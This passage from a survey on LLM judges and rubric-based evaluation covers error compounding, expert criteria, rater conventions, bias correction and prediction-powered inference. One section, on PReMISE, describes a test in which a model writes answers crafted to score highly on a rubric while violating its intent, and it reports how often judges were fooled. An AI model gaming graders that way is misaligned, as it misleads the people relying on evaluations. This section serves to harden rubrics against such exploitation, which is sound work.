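The effects of their other remedies varied with the model and the text. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Judging four or five criteria in one call made little difference on research reports, but every model they tested did worse on coding records, often by more than 10 points. These experiments used only a fifth of the benchmark.

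Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied work that a judge can't fully assess as text. Bankers checked spreadsheets, slides and documents from 24 investment-banking tasks against 2,464 criteria, and two bankers agreed on 92.1% of them. The paper's checker, Gandalf, which can open the files and run calculations, was wrong on 9.2% of criteria when it used Gemini 3 Flash. An Autorubric-based checker, which had access only to the record of the agent's actions, was wrong on 11.1%.

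Gandalf's error rate was 4.8% when confirming a number in a file but 16.1% when judging visual presentation. Its F1 for finding unmet criteria was lower with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol (0.849) than with GPT-5.4 (0.892). A team that upgrades its judge should therefore test the new model's verdicts as well as its severity.

Another option is to train a model specifically for checking. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to turn instructions into checklists. They used the checklists to collect critiques, filtered these in several stages, and trained the checker to prefer better judgments of each constraint. They report that it outperformed o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro at evaluating instruction-following. A model also writes the checklist in place of an expert, so any requirement it leaves out may go unchecked.

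### How errors add up

A judge that is usually right about single criteria will often get something wrong on a long list. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the judge decides each one with 90% accuracy. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are correct is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The total is more reliable than the separate verdicts because errors can cancel out. If a leaflet meets five of the ten criteria, one wrong pass and one wrong fail still leave its score at 5. The judge gives the correct total 46% of the time and is within one point 90% of the time. That may be enough for a developer who compares average scores, but a doctor who wants to know which warning is missing has to rely on the separate verdicts.

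Averaging over many texts removes the random error but not a systematic one. A perfect text can only lose points through mistakes, and a text that meets no criteria can only gain them. If s is the share of criteria that a text really meets, its expected score is

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

Two systems that really meet 80% and 70% of the criteria will score 74% and 66% on average. The better system still ranks first, but the gap falls from 10 points to 8.

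Dücker and colleagues' banking rubrics have a median of 104 criteria. A judge with a 9.2% error rate would average between nine and ten mistakes on a rubric of that length and would almost never judge every criterion correctly. But if the errors are independent and the criteria have equal weight, the random error in the total score has a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points, and it shrinks as the list gets longer.

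Unequal weights can undo this stability. Suppose an answer earns 12 of 20 available points on HealthBench but also contains a harmful claim worth −8. Its correct score is 4/20, or 0.20. If the judge misses the claim, the score is 0.60, even if every other verdict is right.

Judge errors matter even more under all-or-nothing scoring. ComplexConstraints, a benchmark from Mehta and colleagues, passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, and its prompts average 21 criteria. A judge that is 90% accurate on each criterion would pass a perfect answer 11% of the time, and one that is 98% accurate would pass it 65% of the time. Mehta and colleagues attribute the best model's 40.4% pass rate to the difficulty of meeting so many requirements at once, but judge errors could also explain part of the shortfall.

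Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a passage may get every criterion about it wrong. If the errors are concentrated in a few texts, more checklists will be entirely correct, but the scores of those few texts will be much further off. In the extreme case, a judge that gets every criterion right for 90% of texts and every criterion wrong for the rest is still 90% accurate on single criteria.

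### The case for expert criteria and its cost

Mehta and colleagues argue for small criteria written by experts. They work for Surge AI, which supplies such data, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They argue that rules a program can check are too narrow, because nonsense can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas. They also argue that experts notice what a user means. In their example, a user fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, but a literal rubric could reward a list of beginners' vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several responses and describe the user's purpose before writing any criteria.

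The writers also test each criterion on the judge. They grade a response by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. This is a small version of the experiments that damage one quality of a text. In one such test, a judge applying the criterion "avoid alliteration" marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation, so the writers replaced the criterion with a definition of poetic alliteration.

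Mehta and colleagues warn against dividing criteria too finely. A leaflet that gives a dangerous dose could pass the items "states a dose" and "uses milligrams", fail only "states the correct dose", and still get two-thirds of the points. With a single criterion for the correct dose, it would get none.

They also used the criteria as rewards to train a small Qwen model on about 900 prompts. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and it improved on two outside benchmarks. This shows that expert criteria can be useful for training, but the study had no comparison model trained on LLM-written criteria. *RubricBench*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. According to Mehta and colleagues, it found that the same judge was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

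One objection to expert-written rubrics is that they bring back the labour that instructions were meant to save. Sharma and colleagues' ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 requests. The total is close to Lin's 2004 estimate for rating summaries by hand. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. A good rubric may take longer to write than a reference summary for ROUGE.

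But people have to write a rubric only once, while they have to repeat human ratings for every new system. Agnoli and colleagues had no clinical expertise, yet they could apply 41,180 physician-written criteria to a Google product the physicians had not seen. The cost of the rubrics per test falls as a team tests more systems on the same prompts.

A rubric written for one prompt doesn't help with a new one. A hospital that produces thousands of discharge letters can't ask a doctor to write a separate rubric for each patient, because the doctor could check the letter in less time. The hospital could have doctors write detailed rubrics for a few hundred test cases and use them to test its software after each change. For everyday letters, it would need a shared rubric for each type of letter, plus facts from the patient's record, such as the prescribed dose.

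## Studies of what raters know and written criteria leave out

A rubric shared across a recurring task, such as writing discharge letters, works only if the people who write it can put what they want into words. A judge can follow the rubric exactly and still give different verdicts from theirs because the rubric leaves out some of what they mean. They may not even know some of what is missing. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people write criteria and found that several didn't know what they wanted until they had seen some outputs.

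### Criteria that change during grading

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers write pass-or-fail checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit or delete. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

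Nine people with experience building LLM products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The supplied task was to check GPT-3.5's answers to a prompt that asked for up to three well-known entities mentioned in a tweet, leaving out hashtags. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both decided it was enough if most were.

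Some participants also meant different things by the same words. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the "#" character, so it suited only the second. More grading couldn't have helped the first, because every candidate check interpreted the criterion the same way. The first participant had worked out what the criterion meant only after grading several outputs.

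Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they were grading. A new model that makes different mistakes could change the criteria again. Teachers also revise their marking schemes when they see what students get wrong. The argument is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because it had nine participants and one main task, and nobody returned to grade another model's outputs.

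Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have grown used to the model's errors. A judge using the relaxed rule would agree with their later marks in both cases, but in the second it would be applying a lower standard. The marks are also an imperfect record of the participants' opinions, since one participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

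### The same words, a different standard

Trained raters may have a settled standard without writing all of it down. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 decisions from seven benchmarks that people had already rated. They gave the same criteria, without examples, to three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and to two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

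Jev was often about as accurate as the LLM judges at a small fraction of the cost, but it also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the 84 errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors had been independent. On every set of texts rated on a graded scale, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. A vote among several judges can't correct an error they all make, and in this study voting never clearly beat the best single judge.

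Jev and the LLM judges came closer to the raters on some criteria than on others. The table shows how often they chose exactly the same level as the raters.

| Quality judged | Part of the description | Judges and raters | One rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion of an essay | Level 4: "a range of cohesive devices used appropriately" | 36–45% | 45% |
| Grammar of an essay | Level 3: "Some errors in grammar and usage" | 0–19% | 50% |
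| Interest of a chat reply (Persona-Chat) | Top level: "very interesting or presents an interesting fact" | 27% at most | 61% |
| Depth of a conversation | "The system discusses topics in depth" | 4% | 58% |

A reader can find transitional words in an essay and see whether the writer used them well. The phrase "some errors" is harder to apply, because how many count as "some" depends on who is writing. The essays came from English learners in grades 8 to 12, and trained raters had probably learned what to expect from such students. The LLM judges scored grammar one to two levels lower than the raters on average. Gemini gave one essay the lowest level because it had errors in nearly every clause, while both raters gave it level 2.

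The judges' main problem was that they tended to score essays one level too low. Across all the essay criteria, Jev's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the average of the two raters' scores, the same as between the two raters. Adding one level to every score raised exact agreement from 13–30% to 47–60%, compared with 51% between the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this adjustment using the same essays they tested it on, so the improvement may be somewhat exaggerated.

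Raters used the same scale for interest on Persona-Chat and Topical-Chat, but the LLM judges scored Persona-Chat replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low and Topical-Chat replies at most 0.31 too low. Persona-Chat's raters had given the top level much more often (59% of ratings, compared with 35%), perhaps because they compared each reply with others in the same collection. Alternatively, the scale's wording may suit Topical-Chat better, because the top level mentions an interesting fact and Topical-Chat replies draw on supplied facts.

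In other cases, the raters seem to have followed a habit that contradicts the written criterion. One criterion for Topical-Chat asks whether a reply makes good use of a supplied fact. The raters passed all 18 replies in conversations with no supplied fact, while Jev failed 16 of them. A sentence in the prompt could instruct a judge to pass such replies on this criterion. Adopting the raters' habits on factual accuracy would be harder to defend. Two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges correctly marked it down, but this counts as an error under the benchmark's labels.

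Rao and Callison-Burch inferred these conventions from the judges' errors, and they list several other possible causes. The judges may read every criterion too literally, share assumptions from similar training data, or be reluctant to give top scores. Raters also disagree with one another, but random disagreement can't explain the essay scores, because 99.5% of Jev's wrong scores were too low. General strictness probably explains part of the gap, since the judges also scored cohesion about half a level too low, but it doesn't explain why their grammar scores were so much further off.

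The Decider is an exception that weakens the case for missing information as the explanation. It was given the same descriptions and no example essays, yet one version matched the raters' exact level on 51.0% of essay scores, close to the 51.4% agreement between raters. Its training data include human ratings from another of the benchmarks, so it may have learned how people use such scales. Rao and Callison-Burch do not explain the result, but it shows that a model can agree with these raters about as often as they agree with each other, without a longer instruction.

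### Finding criteria and choosing among them

Experts also know which of many reasonable criteria matter. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested whether a model could work this out for legal due diligence, the checks lawyers make before a company commits to a deal. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the task and its source documents, such as draft contracts and internal emails, and had to produce the criteria in a senior lawyer's rubric without seeing the rubric.

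With a single request, the model recovered 78% of the expert criteria. The team raised this to 87% by having the model search the documents one contract clause at a time, search them one stated fact at a time, and follow a company or person from document to document. Each new kind of search added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with a kind of search already in use added at most 1.5.

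But the final pools contained between 336 and 478 criteria, far too many for a usable rubric. The table shows the average number of expert criteria that remained, across four test tasks, when the team kept only the highest-ranked criteria.

| Criteria kept | Automatic ranking | Selection that could see the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

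The expert rubrics had 62 criteria on average, so the pool contained about 54 of them, but the 60 top-ranked criteria covered only about 22. This loss is largely due to the ranking, which scores each criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the theory that the model will repeat important points. If the pool has six overlapping criteria about the contract price, all six rank high, while the only criterion about a missing insurance certificate ranks low. Choosing a criterion that adds a new point at each step might work much better. However, two methods in which a language model removed criteria did worse than the simple ranking on a measure that combines coverage and precision.

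These percentages are uncertain because there were only four test tasks, and the model that generated the criteria was also used to match them to the expert's, with no human check. A criterion missing from the expert rubric could still be useful, since another lawyer might have included it.

Shankar and colleagues also compared checks based on human-chosen criteria with checks from a fully automatic system. For 100 product descriptions, the researchers chose four criteria, and the resulting checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. The automatic system's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On medical records, the two sets caught the same share of bad outputs, but the set based on human criteria used three checks and the automatic set used five. The researchers chose the criteria and labelled the outputs themselves, which gave their choices an advantage.

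### Auditing and repairing a rubric

People's choices between pairs of answers are another source of unwritten criteria. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for rubrics that apply to many prompts, starts from 1,000 such choices. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the answers. The software groups similar differences and a model rewrites each group as one criterion, until about 20 distinct criteria remain.

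PReMISE then audits the rubric by testing the judge that uses it. The audit covers four properties:

- **Structure.** Each criterion should cover one behaviour and be clear enough to apply.
- **Reliability.** Different judges, repeated runs and reworded criteria should give similar results.
- **Preference fit.** The rubric should apply to the prompts and help a judge predict which answer people preferred.
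- **Resistance to exploitation.** One model writes answers that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and the judge scores them. Another model, which can't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer is a real violation. The "fooled" rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

A judge using a rubric that rewards "helpful, factual and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that gives the return period as 60 days, although the shop allows 30.

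If the audit finds that the rubric fits human preferences poorly, PReMISE removes criteria that separate the answers without favouring the one people chose. Length is a typical example, since two answers often differ in length but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. If the rubric is easy to exploit, a model rewrites the rubric's criteria, for instance by capping the score of any answer that invents a fact. PReMISE accepts a rewrite only if the fooled rate falls and agreement among judges stays above a set limit.

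The table compares the results with those of three other methods for deriving rubrics: Auto-Rubric, AgentEval and Inverse CAI.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Fooled | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, first version | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
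| PReMISE, after rewriting | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No rubric was best on every property. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubric agreed well with each other, but attacks on the judge succeeded more than half the time. Each of PReMISE's repairs mostly fixed the problem it was designed for. Selection improved the prediction of preferences but left the rubric nearly as easy to exploit, while rewriting made the rubric harder to exploit but did little to improve prediction.

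The selected rubric predicted preferences no better than Auto-Rubric's, and with a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, it did worse than using no rubric at all. The fooled rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model reported in a sample. A rubric built from preferences can also inherit the raters' mistakes. If people choose confident answers over correct ones, selection will keep a criterion that rewards confidence. Roy and colleagues exclude rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits.

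### When qualified raters disagree

Legal experts often disagree even when they share the same materials. Nagl describes a German practice exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied one such disagreement in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three qualified examiners and 26 LLM judges scored 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

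The examiners and judges largely agreed except on three essays, all on the same question. These reached the correct conclusion but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the legal exception that decides part of the case. The rules give 0 to 1 point for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which category applies when an answer omits the decisive section. The table includes the three judges the team studied most closely.

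| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Examiners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

All six had noticed the missing section in the first essay. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, but B and C gave credit because the candidate had discussed good faith, which is what the section is about. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings consistent with the rules. The pass mark is 15 out of 30 for three questions, so a six-point difference on one of them could easily decide whether a candidate passes.

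Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on these essays, which the team counts as in or near the range of Examiners B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, came close to Examiner A's scores, but it agreed poorly with all three examiners on the other essays. No judge consistently reproduced A's reading. The pattern did not depend on the judge's size, price or developer.

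Sixteen of the 22 judges averaged between 6 and 8, four averaged slightly less and two slightly more. On the first essay, the three judges in the table rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that none of the three examiners had used, but their scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3. On a benchmark that measures agreement with that average, these judges would therefore score well, while a judge that graded exactly like Examiner A would score poorly.

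The three judges' scores for all 15 essays had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, alpha was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners, so the judges' greater consistency comes almost entirely from the one point that the rules leave open. The sample is too small to show how common A's reading is among Thai examiners. The 26 judges also can't be treated as 26 independent opinions, because models trained on similar data may share the same default.

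Candidates can reach different answers that are both right. Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a solution wrong for differing from the model solution if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. The examiner also must not penalise an error again in later steps that follow from it. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader on either rule. A grader that compares answers with a single model solution could score well on ordinary scripts and still break both rules.

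German law also lets each examiner set their own standard, as long as they apply it equally to every script. An evaluator built to match the average of several examiners may therefore apply a standard that none of them chose. Giving it one examiner's rubric would follow the law more closely.

### Examples, guidelines and population data

The simplest remedy is to give the judge the raters' own guidelines, but that may not be enough. The essay judges already had the level descriptions from the raters' rubric but lacked the raters' training. This fits Murugadoss and colleagues' earlier finding that full annotation guidelines barely improved GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people. On the other graded sets, Rao and Callison-Burch used their own versions of the criteria, so the raters' instructions might contain some of the missing conventions.

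Sample answers can show what a description leaves vague, such as how many errors a level 3 essay may have. According to Nagl, human raters agree more when a rubric comes with sample answers or training. The evidence for LLM judges is mixed. In Huynh and colleagues' study, added context and scored examples helped GPT-4o but slightly hurt Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody has yet tried sample essays on the grammar scale. Rao and Callison-Burch propose trying them, along with a new scale that names visible features and doesn't define the top level as "native-like". They also suggest giving the current descriptions to untrained people. If those people were as strict as the LLM judges, the strictness would probably come from the descriptions.

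A prompt could also describe the population, for example by stating that the writers are learners in grades 8 to 12 and reporting how often raters gave each level. This too is untested, and it could raise exact agreement only by leading the judge to give common scores more often. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, predictions that ignored the replies matched 60.0% of the human ratings, more than any of the three LLM judges did. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether the judge ranks the texts better.

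These additions can't settle a question that the people in charge have left open. If the Thai Bar Council decided that omitting the decisive section makes the reasoning unusable, it could add a sentence saying so to its rules. An exam office could add the same sentence to an LLM judge's prompt, though Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't test whether the judges would follow it. Until the Council decides, the office could have the judge score each essay once under each reading and send any essay with widely different scores to an examiner.

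## When evaluator scores can stand in for human ratings

An LLM judge can make mistakes even when the people in charge have settled what an instruction means and their verdict on any output counts as correct. A team that wants to use the judge's verdicts in place of theirs needs to know how those mistakes affect the result. The effect depends on whether the team needs a system's average score or verdicts on individual texts.

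### Correcting a pass rate

A pass-or-fail judge has a true-accept rate a, the share of good outputs it accepts, and a false-accept rate f, the share of bad outputs it accepts. If θ is the share of a system's outputs that are really good, the judge will on average accept a share p:

p = aθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (a − f)

A judge might accept 90% of good leaflets and 20% of bad ones. If 60 of 100 leaflets are good, it would accept 54 good and 8 bad, so the observed rate would be 62%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60.

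Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Like the checklist totals discussed earlier, uncorrected scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With the judge above, the uncorrected score is right only when 67% of the leaflets are good.

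The correction fixes the average but doesn't change the individual verdicts. 8 of the 62 accepted leaflets are still bad, and 6 of the 38 rejected ones are good.

People also have to label some outputs to measure a and f. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, labelling 100 good and 100 bad leaflets would give the corrected 60% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and having the judge score more leaflets would not reduce it. Labelling 200 random leaflets and ignoring the judge would give the same margin. In this example, the correction doesn't reduce the number of labels needed unless the team can reuse a and f for later batches or other systems.

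Small labelled sets are especially risky when the quality being measured is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews are similar. In the labelled pairs, the judge identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. At those rates, the correction would reduce an observed share of 5% to 2.2%. If the judge had wrongly marked 2 dissimilar pairs instead of 3, the corrected share would be 3.4%.

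### When error rates differ between systems

Suppose 60% of a second system's leaflets are also good, but its bad ones are fluent, and the judge accepts 40% of them. Out of every 100 leaflets, the judge accepts 54 good ones and 16 bad ones, so the second system scores 70%.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Really good | 60% | 60% |
| Accepted by the judge | 62% | 70% |
| Corrected with the first system's error rates | 60% | 71% |
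| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 60% | 60% |

Using the first system's error rates for both makes the false gap wider, because the formula divides any mismatch by a − f. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when a new batch has a different share of good outputs. But their result assumes the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is good, which isn't true when the judge is swayed by fluent errors. A team therefore has to measure the error rates for each system and each task.

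Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which an LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

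The problem was partly visible in the difference a − f, known as Youden's J, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A value of 0 means that the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Using separate error rates didn't make the comparison usable, because dividing by 0.09 produced an interval more than 100 points wide.

A comparison can be wrong even when J looks reassuring. On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 and 0.52 for the two models, a difference that could have been due to chance. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that every comparison report both error rates and J for each system, with their uncertainty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that allows error rates to vary between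 groups of outputs, but it helps only if a team knows where the rates vary.

### Combining many scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. The judge scores a large number of outputs, people label a small random sample, and the judge scores that sample too. The estimate is

judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled ones

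Suppose an LLM judge accepts 62% of 10,000 leaflets that no doctor has read. On another 200 leaflets, chosen at random, doctors accept 118 (59%) and the judge accepts 126 (63%). The judge's rate on this sample is 4 points too high, so we subtract 4 points from 62% and estimate that doctors would accept 58% of the 10,000 leaflets. The same method works for scores on a scale and for fixed metrics such as BLEU.

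A poor judge can add more noise than information. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled ones)

A weight of 0 leaves the judge out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With the best weight and very many unlabelled outputs, the variance of the estimate (its squared standard error) is (1 − r²) times the variance from human labels alone, where r is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. If 60% of leaflets are good, r² is 0.50 for the judge that accepts 90% of good leaflets and 20% of bad ones, so with 200 human labels the margin of error falls from 6.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

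Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because it assumes less about the labelled sample. If doctors read too many bad leaflets, prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate, while the correction still works as long as those leaflets are as easy to judge as other bad ones. A team that can label a random sample from each system has little reason to use the correction. Prediction-powered inference also did better in Fiedler's biology test, where it put Gemma ahead, although by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

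Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to comparisons between translation systems. For each source text, they calculated the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their evaluator scores. They tested this on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 by treating all the human scores as the truth and repeatedly drawing small samples.

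The 95% confidence intervals computed from the scores of GEMBA, a prompted LLM judge, without any human labels were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human labels alone. BLEU scores also made the prediction-powered intervals narrower, though much less than MetricX scores did.

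Gao and colleagues then ranked evaluators by how many human labels they save. For each pair of systems, they correlated the differences in human ratings with the differences in evaluator scores, then averaged the squared correlations over all pairs. If this average, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, is 0.4, a team can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves only 25%. A negative correlation saves as much as a positive one of the same size, because the weight can be negative.

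This ranking of evaluators differs considerably from rankings by system-level agreement with human scores, including soft pairwise accuracy. The evaluator that ranks systems best on its own may therefore not be the best one to combine with human labels. The evidence covers only translation, and Gao and colleagues don't model disagreement between raters. In their simulations, the standard significance test gave too many false positives when there were few labels, so they suggest a permutation test for small samples.

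### A limit on the saving

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- People and the judge each give every output a yes-or-no verdict.
- People label a random sample of the model's outputs.
- The estimate must be right on average, whatever the judge's error rates are.
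- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model produces a good one.

An estimate of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r²). Under the last assumption, r² is at most 0.5, so the largest possible reduction is a factor of 2, even if the judge scores millions of outputs.

A good model is hard for a weaker judge to evaluate. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are good, and the judge accepts 88% of the good ones and 42% of the bad ones, so it is right 85% of the time. In every 100 outputs, it rejects about 11 good ones and 6 bad ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Its r² with human ratings is only 0.14, which means that using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 14%.

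High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores can replace human ratings. People accept 90% of this model's outputs, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 90% of the time without reducing the number of human ratings needed. A judge with 90% agreement could also score one system 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so only a gap of more than 20 points between the systems would guarantee the right order.

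The last assumption suits tasks in which judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. A judge that is given the correct dose can be far more accurate than the model that wrote the leaflet. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' limit for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 4. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving. In the first leaflet example, the judge is wrong on 14% of outputs and 40% of the outputs are bad, so the limit is 5.7, but the actual saving is a factor of 2.

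In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible factor usually stayed below 2, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions.

The limit applies to labels for one system. A team could avoid it by reusing error rates from another system, but that again relies on the assumption that failed in Fiedler's comparisons. Labeling more of the outputs that are hardest to judge may also help somewhat.

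### Taking one rater's place

Some teams need labels for individual texts, for example to build a dataset, and want to know whether a judge can do the work of another rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a procedure with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels them too.
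2. Leave out one person. For each text, measure how closely that person's label and the judge's label match the labels of the remaining people.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, since human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the reduced share.
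5. Repeat this for each person, and correct for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge does at least as well as one doctor on 80 of 100 leaflets, and the doctor does at least as well as the judge on 85. The judge wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.20). A pass can therefore mean that the judge is slightly worse than a doctor but worth using for its price.

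None of six models from 2024 passed on SummEval or MT-Bench with a plain prompt. On SummEval, two of them passed on average after Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had the highest result on SummEval for the test's companion measure, the average share from step 3. Its share was 0.62, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. GPT-4o had a share of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some scores being much more common than others, so a judge may benefit from giving the most common score.

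The procedure works badly when many people each label only a few texts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which left too little data to test the judge against any one of them. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) solve this in *AltRA-Test* by comparing panels of annotators instead of individuals. Their software repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by a tenth, so if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must be significantly above 0.56.

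Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations when they reasoned before answering, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. The second figure is probably somewhat high, since trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results varied widely by task, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every judge passed, to persuasiveness, where none did.

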